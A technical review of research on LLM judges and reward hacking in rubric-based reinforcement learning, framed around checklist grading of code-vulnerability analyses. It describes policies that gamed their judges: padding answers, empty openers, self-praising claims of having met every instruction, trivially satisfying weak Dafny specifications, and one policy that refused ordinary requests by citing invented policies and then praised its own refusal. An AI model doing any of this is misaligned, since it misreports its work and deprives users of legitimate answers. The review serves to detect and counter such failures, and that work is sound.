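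The table shows how often several judges said yes, across ten such responses and five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

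The researchers discovered the problem when a policy in training began to produce only such openers and Qwen2.5-72B kept rewarding them.

The same Qwen2.5-72B that accepted two-thirds of empty answers agreed closely with other graders on ordinary responses, so this agreement did not reveal the weakness. Its kappa was 0.88 with human graders and 0.89 with GPT-4o, slightly higher than the agreement between Li and colleagues' two judges. GPT-4o shared the weakness to a lesser degree. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step" as an answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

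Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. When the judge sees an easy question, it may solve the problem itself, find that its result matches the reference, and grade its own answer instead of the response. If so, withholding the source code from the checklist judge in *From SFT to RL* may help, because the judge can't rediscover the flaw itself and credit the response with that analysis.

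Making the judge reason before its verdict did not reliably protect it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning and took a majority vote over five attempts. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one general question set, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K. The short justification that the checklist judge writes for each grade is therefore weak evidence that it has compared the explanation with the checklist.

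These judges date from 2024 to mid-2025 and include neither GPT-OSS-120B nor any current leading model. An empty response would also be less likely to pass a flaw checklist, because the judge would first have to find a named type of flaw in it. Only a narrower finding carries over, which is that a judge can have the right answer in its prompt and still not compare the response with it.

### Renamed variables and confident comments

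A subtler test changes a response's appearance but not its substance. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, did this with solutions to coding problems. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They made changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour, such as adding a comment that read "correct code", replacing the variable names with random 24-letter strings, or adding comments that misdescribed the task. The judges had the problem description but no reference solution.

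The results for C++ show how often each judge's verdict was right:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect programs** | | | |
| Unchanged | 58.4% | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| With a "correct code" comment | 49.0% | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| With random variable names | 52.8% | 62.8% | 66.7% |
| **Correct programs** | | | |
| Unchanged | 89.5% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| With comments that misdescribe the task | 67.1% | 66.7% | 50.7% |

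In tests by Moon and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about 16 more incorrect programs in every hundred when they added a two-word comment. Longer variable names that carried no information had a similar effect, which grew with their length. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring didn't remove the biases.

Newer models have since superseded all of these. The test is also harder than checklist grading in one respect, because the judge has to work out whether a program is correct without a reference. Even when the C++ programs were unchanged, GPT-4o accepted about four in ten incorrect ones.

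A bias of this sort would distort GRPO mainly when it affects some responses to a prompt more than others. The variable names in a vulnerability report come from the code under review, so all eight responses to a prompt mention much the same names. If the names made the judge a little more generous, all eight rewards would rise together, and subtracting the group mean would remove most of the effect. But a confident tone varies between responses. If "this is definitely the root cause" earns a better grade than "this may be the root cause", training will reinforce the confident wording whether or not the cause is right.

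The same distinction applies to *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), which changed the judge's instructions but not the code. The judges picked the better of two candidates, and cues in the prompt pulled their choice towards the candidate the cues favoured. With a GPT-based judge, irrelevant material lowered accuracy on unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. A training program uses the same prompt for every response, so a fixed cue wouldn't favour one response over another in the same way. But a poorly chosen prompt could still make the grades noisier, and a policy could learn to write such cues into its own responses.

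Names in code can also mislead the models that read it. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that models sometimes reach different conclusions about a program when its names change but its behaviour doesn't. Because the paper tests comprehension rather than judging, its relevance to checklist training is mainly to the policy and the checklist writer. For example, either might be misled by a function called `check_length` that checks nothing.

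### Reasoning that doesn't match the facts

The test closest to the null-pointer explanation would keep the verdict and the quoted line but replace a correct explanation with a wrong one. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) does something similar for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. It rewrites the agent's stated reasoning but leaves its actions and observations unchanged. Across 800 recorded attempts, this raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

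Invented signs of progress misled judges more effectively than changes of style. In a vulnerability report, the equivalent might be a claim to have traced every caller of the greeting function and confirmed that none limits the length of `name`. The checklist judge cannot check this claim because it does not have the code. The web judges did have the record of actions and observations, but many still believed the account over the record. Better prompts and more computation for the judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The section on countermeasures covers another option, judges that can run tools.

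*C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether judges notice two kinds of flaw in a chain of reasoning. It either changes a step so that it no longer follows from the ones before it, or deletes steps that the conclusion needs. The null-pointer story resembles the first flaw, since the line just before the copy contradicts it. "Unsafe copy" resembles the second, because it is true but doesn't mention the missing length check. The ranking of judges in *C2-Faith* depends on the task, so GPT-OSS-120B's good result on wrong root causes doesn't guarantee that it can tell a complete explanation from a vague one, as the checklist's half marks require.

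### Faults in the rubric itself

A judge can also apply a rubric faithfully and reward a bad answer because the rubric's criteria require one. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) test this in *ImpossibleRubrics*, using much newer models than most of the experiments above used. Each task includes a few documents and a request for a conclusion that the documents don't support. An honest answer has to explain why the conclusion can't be drawn.

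One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials. The judge followed the rubric correctly and gave 100 out of 100 to an answer that asserted 0.0% and 36 to an honest one.

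In the full experiment, a model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an attacking answer, designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades it alongside an honest one. Opus 5 then checks the attacking answer against a certificate, a prepared list of what the documents do and don't support. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

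| Rubric | Exploited on 150 tasks | Exploited on 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| Written by GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic: be decisive, cite sources, don't hedge | | 64% |
| Written from the certificate | | 0% |

The hard tasks are ones that at least two of three reference models had failed, so the rates in the last column are high by design. Even so, seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that attackers exploited at least as often as the crude generic one. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria act as an "attack roadmap" because they show the attacker which claims to make. Attackers exploited the other four models' rubrics less often than the generic one, so specific criteria don't necessarily make a rubric easier to exploit.

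A flaw checklist is very specific, down to the line the response should quote. But a policy in training has no access to its checklist. It can only learn which kinds of answers tend to score well across many examples, so it is in a much weaker position than an attacker who can read the rubric.

The last row of the table supports basing checklists on a reference item. Rubrics written from the certificate resisted all 45 attacks, as one would hope when the writer knows the right answer. However, the final check used the same certificate, so it would have missed any error in the certificate itself. The checklist writer in *From SFT to RL* also has a reference, consisting of the patch and the CVE description, and its mistakes are more likely to come from vague descriptions or patches that only add lines.

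When Qin and colleagues regraded 60 cases with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the choice of judge never changed whether the rubric counted as exploited, although only 10 of the cases involved a certificate violation. Results varied much more with the model that checked the certificate. On the same 45 attacking answers, the exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. So even current models, given a written list of what is and isn't supported, disagree widely on which answers break the rules. The other two models also flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged, but all three used the same certificates, so this agreement has the same weakness as Li and colleagues' kappa.

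Qin and colleagues also ran a milder test without an attacker. For 18 of the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and they selected the one that scored highest on a rubric written by Claude Opus. The selected answer was honest in all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. The other five tasks had none, so the selected answer was dishonest in 27.8% of tasks overall, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. GRPO falls somewhere between the two tests. The policy can't see the rubric, but training favours higher-scoring answers over thousands of updates, which is much stronger selection than one choice among five.

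## Training runs in which the score rises and the answers do not improve

A judge that does well on a fixed set of responses can still fail in training, because the policy's responses keep changing. The failure may be hard to notice because a policy that exploits its judge gets steadily higher scores, whereas performance visibly collapsed when the CWE reward pushed a policy into labeling everything safe. Researchers detect this kind of failure by grading the same responses with both the judge that supplies the reward and a grader that has no influence on training. The experiments below used medical, scientific, mathematical and general prompts, and none used flaw checklists, so applying their results to code security is an inference.

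### A second grade that training never uses

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated automatically from reference responses. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

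In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a cheap, weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Li and colleagues chose for code security. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses with the same rubrics, for measurement only. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict:

| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
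|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the panel on about 8% of criteria, but Li and colleagues found one mistake in 400 when they checked its root-cause verdicts by hand. Deciding whether a medical answer "explains" something is probably vaguer than comparing a diagnosis with a known flaw.

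These percentages are shares of all judgments. The untrained policy meets few criteria, so wrong credits are a larger share of the credits given. In medicine, the panel credits the policy with about 29% of the rubric weight. If that also holds for the judgments in the table, GPT-OSS-120B credits 29 − 3.2 + 4.8 = 30.6% of criteria, and 4.8 of those 30.6 points, or 16%, are wrong. By the same calculation, 10.3 of GPT-4o-mini's 32.5 points, or 32%, are wrong.

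To follow this during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of those new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Here is an invented example with five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge at step 100 | Judge at step 125 | Panel members who accept at step 125 |
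|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Unmet | Met | 3 |
| B | 3 | Unmet | Met | 0 |
| C | 2 | Unmet | Met | 1 |
| D | 4 | Met | Met | 0 |
| E | 1 | Unmet | Unmet | 0 |

The new credits are A, B and C, with a total weight of 10. B, which has a weight of 3, is the only one that all three panel members reject, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. C doesn't count as wrong because only two members reject it, which makes the measure conservative. D is also a wrong credit, but the rate excludes it because it isn't new.

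### Weak and strong judges in training

With the weak judge, wrong credits came to make up most of what the policy gained:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising in both fields. In medicine, the panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, so the later gains in reward brought no improvement by the panel's standard. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. Their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

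The results on HealthBench were similar. The weak-judge policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

The rise in the exploitation rate may overstate how much the cheating grew. The policy writes new responses at every checkpoint, so some criteria switch from unmet to met by chance. Once real progress slows, the policy earns fewer of its new credits, and wrong credits can make up a larger share without becoming more common. This doesn't affect the declines in the panel's score and the HealthBench score.

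Some of the 15–28% of the strong judge's new credits that were counted as wrong may also have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with experts' pass and fail labels on about 3,200 medical judgments, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. These scores give little reason to trust a single panel member over GPT-OSS-120B when the two disagree. Unanimous rejection by three models is stronger evidence than one model's opinion, but it could still be mistaken. Each setting also had only one training run.

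### How judges gave too much credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the judge's explanation with the panel's and wrote a sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types of error. The last column below gives a possible example of each type from the greeting function, where `strcpy(buf, name)` overflows because the code never checks the length of `name`.

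| Type of error | Share | Possible equivalent in code security |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion has several parts and the response meets only some | 36.0% | Full reasoning marks for the missing length check, though the response never says what the overflow does |
| The judge infers something the response doesn't state | 34.6% | The response quotes the `strcpy` line and reports an overflow, and the judge fills in the missing length check itself |
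| The judge accepts a related idea, or the right general topic | 29.4% | The response blames a missing null check, and the judge accepts it because the checklist also describes a missing check |

The reasoning check looks vulnerable to all three. It asks for both a cause and a consequence, and judges credited compound criteria of this kind too easily. The half mark helps because a judge that notices something is missing can give half credit, and a judge that doesn't notice over-credits the answer by 0.2 instead of 0.4.

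The second type of error is probably the most dangerous for code. Any reader who knows C can supply the explanation for a line such as `strcpy(buf, name)`, so a judge could easily credit the response with an analysis that only the judge has made. Most of GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes in the hand check resemble the third type.

The evidence check should be less vulnerable, because the response either contains the snippet or it doesn't. But the judge also has to recognise variations with the same meaning, so it could mistakenly accept a nearby line that involves the same variable.

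GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, with the three types in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge would therefore probably reduce all three in code security too, without eliminating any of them.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

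gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.3 and −0.8, the gap is −0.5. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with a weak judge it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

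This may be difficult to apply to flaw checklists. A medical rubric in the prompt lists what the policy should cover, and the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. A flaw checklist in the prompt would give away the answer, so the policy could write a convincing analysis without examining the code. Li and colleagues got poor results from training on such analyses, so a closing gap might not mean that the policy has improved.

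### Better rubric scores for worse answers

A policy can also score well because the rubric leaves something out, even if the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it then compared them without the rubrics.

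The rubric-free ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These rubrics give 90.2% of their weight to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and 8.6% to the absence of errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

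Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to check the cause.

The rubric-free judges weren't neutral about length either. They had instructions to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

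By the same classification, a flaw checklist for vulnerable code rewards only presence, since all three dimensions score something the response should contain. For fixed code, the verdict carries 0.4 of the weight and rewards the absence of the old flaw. Averaged over a pair of vulnerable and fixed code, 80% of the weight therefore rewards presence. Padding has less effect on the score than in medicine, because a response can't earn more once it satisfies the three items, though hedging between several causes could still raise the score.

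### Habits that accompany correct answers

In ordinary training runs, a judge's biases overlap and nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added biases on purpose. Their environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to grade the answer with a rubric and a second to look for a particular habit:

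reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the habit is present, otherwise 0)

The four habits were using certain words, ending with a kind phrase, praising the answer, and following a fixed three-part format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each habit on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. They defined the start of hacking as the training step by which the habit had become common among top-scoring answers and the biased reward had diverged from the rubric score.

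They suspected that the policy would discover a habit sooner if the habit already tended to appear in good answers. They measured this tendency with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that the habit is more common in successful answers. For example, if a word appears in 20 of 100 successful answers and 10 of 100 unsuccessful ones, the odds ratio is (20/80) / (10/90) = 2.25.

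| Habit | Dataset | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Kind phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The order isn't perfect, but the three habits with the highest ratios all took hold by step 116, while self-praise took about 460 steps or more. This is probably because GRPO reinforces everything in a high-reward response, so a habit that often appears in good answers becomes more common even before the policy benefits much from it. No hacking appeared in the other two settings, kind phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that those habits were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

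Correct analyses tend to quote code, since it is hard to explain a flaw without pointing at it. In a made-up example where 80 of 100 correct analyses quoted the right line and only 20 of 100 incorrect ones did, the odds ratio would be (80/20) / (20/80) = 16. Six runs with ratios around 1 can't show how quickly training would amplify a habit with a ratio of 16. But it is clear enough that a policy in checklist training should learn to quote code early, and if its judge gives reasoning marks for quotations, the policy should learn that early too.

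The policy that learned to praise itself discovered its habit last and scored lowest on HealthBench, at 36.1. Of the two that discovered their habits earlier, the one that learned to use certain words scored 44.4 and the one that learned to use kind phrases scored 43.2. The untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained without an added bias scored 47.4. Perhaps a habit that is compatible with good answers interferes less with the real task. A policy that learns to quote code may likewise keep getting better at finding flaws for a while, which would make the weakness in its explanations harder to see.

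Once the policy discovered a habit, the habit spread faster if the policy could produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the word, phrase and praise habits at least 95% of the time, but the fixed format only 66% of the time, and the format spread much more slowly. Quoting code alone can raise a policy's score only so far, because the policy must also choose the right line, which is harder than copying it.

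### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A judge's weakness is harmless if the policy never writes anything that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates together and call the result exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 20% of the time receives about 2 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses receives about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so training should amplify the first pattern sooner.

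Lyu and colleagues tested this with a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The patterns were empty answers like those Zhao and colleagues had found, such as a lone bracket or "Thought process:", and claims that the answer was correct. The policy almost never produced these on its own, so the researchers first trained it to do so at controlled rates. In 12 of 36 runs, the policy went on to exploit its judge. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

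A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems.

Li and colleagues' hand check allows a rough estimate of exposure for code. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 14.75% of all the untrained policy's responses. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92 rewards per 256 responses, or 0.75%. GPT-OSS-120B's observed rate is at most 0.25%, though a sample of 400 can't rule out a true rate above 0.75%. The comparison is loose because the wrong responses that GPT-4.1 mini accepted had many different errors, while each pattern in the mathematics runs was close to a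 single string. It still suggests that GPT-4.1 mini would be a risky judge for this training and GPT-OSS-120B a much safer one.

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy initially answered correctly about 17% of the time. This fits GRPO's formula, which gives a very large advantage to the only passing answer in a group. Li and colleagues' training examples are also mostly hard, so an occasional false acceptance could influence training more than its frequency suggests.

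### Judges that reason before they grade

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that output a score directly with judges that first write out their reasoning. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward for training policies to answer general requests.

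Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. The training judge gave most of them nearly perfect scores, while the scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Using larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline.

Policies trained against reasoning judges received high scores from GPT-OSS-120B too, but they had learned to deceive it. The best-documented one, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused the request by citing a violation of a policy it had invented, wrote a line that seemed to mark the end of the response, and then added an assessment praising the refusal. One request it refused this way was for 350 words on habits that lead to success. All 100 responses the researchers inspected used this strategy.

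The trick still worked on GPT-OSS-120B after Liu and colleagues rewrote the grading prompt to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%.

The checklist judge for code is also GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting. This trick shouldn't work for code, because a refusal doesn't name the type of flaw and would fail the verdict gate. But a response could still pass the gate by naming the right flaw and then add a fake assessment of its own reasoning.

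A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test set again failed to predict how GPT-OSS-120B would score the policies trained against that judge. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet after training, GPT-OSS-120B gave low scores to the policies trained against the non-reasoning judge and high scores to those trained against the reasoning judge.

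Adding a rubric didn't solve the problem either. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it both in its own training and when grading the policy. The judge's agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still hacked it. These rubrics were based on the request and general grading rules, without a reference answer, so they were much less specific than a flaw checklist. The result suggests that a rubric can't be relied on to stop policies from hacking a judge that doesn't reason, but it is weaker evidence about checklists built from a reference answer.

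Judges that learned from short explanations, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse hacking than those that learned from medium ones, averaging 200 tokens. Neither kind generally did as well as the judges that wrote about 980 tokens.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

Self-praise also appears in training runs where nobody planted a bias. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for following complicated instructions, describes training Llama 4 Maverick against a judge with a rubric. Early in the project, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge.

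In one example from *AdvancedIF*, the task was to write an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with exactly five exclamation marks. The policy trained against an untuned judge wrote the invitation, miscounted the exclamation marks, and rewrote the whole text several times, commenting on its corrections. The policy trained against a judge tuned on human grades wrote a normal invitation. The tuned judge also agreed more closely with people, with an F1 score of 0.728 compared with 0.515 for the untuned judge. *AdvancedIF* gives only examples of reward hacking and doesn't report how often it happened.

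*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a case closer to the reasoning check. As training went on, the policy's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt had asked for. By step 600, all eight responses got full marks in 41.2% of groups. The rubric could then no longer distinguish a response with a derivation from one that only included the claim.

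Wang and colleagues list further reports of length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone in real training runs, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Huang and colleagues. In a vulnerability report, self-praise would be a sentence such as "this fully explains the root cause" after an explanation that doesn't. The judge in code security can check the explanation against the expected mechanism in its checklist, which makes the false claim easier to catch than in an open-ended task.

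### Weak specifications under an exact checker

Replacing the judge with an exact program removes the judge's errors but not errors in the criteria. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers can formally specify what a program must do. A verifier then either proves that the program meets the specification or rejects it. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, which includes some partial credit for programs that compiled but didn't verify.

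Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks. One of them, about packing cowbells, had a specification that required only a non-negative result, so the model returned zero:

```
ensures result >= 0    // all that the specification demands
result := 0;           // the model's program
```

Another task was to calculate the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model wrote a program that only called that function. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

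Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts. A later filter gives some idea of how common weak tasks were. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task for difficulty and for how faithful and revealing its specification was. Of 677 tasks from the source behind the first run, 196 passed. A new run on filtered tasks from several sources peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The filter also removed easy tasks, and the answer format changed, so the drop in scores doesn't directly measure the earlier hacking.

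The incentive to exploit the reward is even stronger when the model writes the specification itself. In *Re:Form* (2025), the model learned to write specifications so weak that the Dafny verifier accepted them trivially. *SpecRL* (2026) gives empty specifications no reward, because one that verifies could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

In checklist training, a separate model writes the checklist and the policy never sees it, so the policy can't weaken it or copy an answer from it. The score could still rise without the answers improving if the checklist is too vague. For example, if a vague CVE description leads to a checklist that requires only "unsafe memory handling", even a perfect judge would have to accept an explanation that doesn't identify a specific flaw, and the policy would learn that vague explanations are enough.

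### From medical answers to code

The medical experiments are the closest match for checklist training because they use GRPO, rubrics derived from reference material and, in the strong-judge runs, the same judge. But their rubrics average about 26 criteria, so one wrong credit typically moves the reward by about 4%. On a flaw checklist, a wrong credit for reasoning adds 0.2 or 0.4, though wrong credits may be rarer on code because the checklist describes one specific mechanism.

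Code security also has a safeguard in the fixed version of each function, which penalises habits such as reporting an overflow wherever `strcpy` appears. Medicine has no equivalent check on answers that add another disclaimer. The results on instruction following apply least to code security, because a model can't identify a flaw by adopting a polished tone or claiming success.

The scores of Li and colleagues' finished models barely changed when a second judge regraded their answers, whereas in the weak-judge runs an independent grader's score falls far behind the training judge's. But agreement between two judges doesn't rule out exploitation, because the fake refusals fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

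Exploitation is more likely in the November version of *VULPO*, because the error-prone GPT-4.1-mini supplied both the rewards and the test scores. Using GPT-OSS-120B to regrade responses from several points in that policy's training would show whether its explanations improved along with its score.

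## Trials of countermeasures

A stronger judge reduced exploitation in the medical runs but didn't end it, and the self-internalization gap only helps decide when to stop training. Researchers have also tried testing rubrics for weaknesses before training, giving judges better ways to check their verdicts, and changing how marks turn into a reward. None of these experiments trained a model to find security flaws, so their implications for the code checklist are inferred from how each method works.

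### Splitting broad criteria

If every response in a group satisfies a criterion, it gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) split such criteria into narrower ones. A model drafts a rubric after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. Whenever more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, the model breaks it into finer points. Filters remove criteria that overlap with others or favour a weak model's response over a strong one's. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals, when the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20. A last step reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree with each other, so that one quality isn't counted several times.

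The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better of two responses on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, with different rubrics.

| Rubric | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% |
| Written after reading sample responses | 66.8% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% |

Most of the improvement over the worst rubric came from reading sample responses. The further 3.2 points from splitting and filtering could be noise, since there were only 350 pairs. Sample quality also matters, and the final figure fell from 73.3% to 60.3% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the two models writing the samples.

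In training, the new rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's reward by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. This comparison is weak evidence of an advantage because each percentage is measured on a different rubric, and the same gain in marks is a larger percentage when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 20% to 52% of the marks on a hard rubric is a 160% improvement, while a rise from 70% to 80% on an easy one is a 14% improvement. The results on HealthBench-Hard are better evidence because physicians wrote its criteria. Shen and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points there in instruction following, 12.5 in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy.

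### Attacking a rubric before training

A rubric for a question about France's capital might check only that the answer names Paris, so a response that also puts Paris in Asia would get full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Rubric Armor* to introduce RubricArmor, a method that looks for such gaps before training begins.

An attacking model writes a response meant to satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the response gets full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three rounds without an accepted revision.

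Rubrics from this process picked the better response in 77.09% of comparisons, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for Zhang and colleagues' method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.11% for rubrics written in one step. On JudgeBench the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain there came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy dropped to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response, perhaps because some of the defects were imaginary and the repairs penalised good answers.

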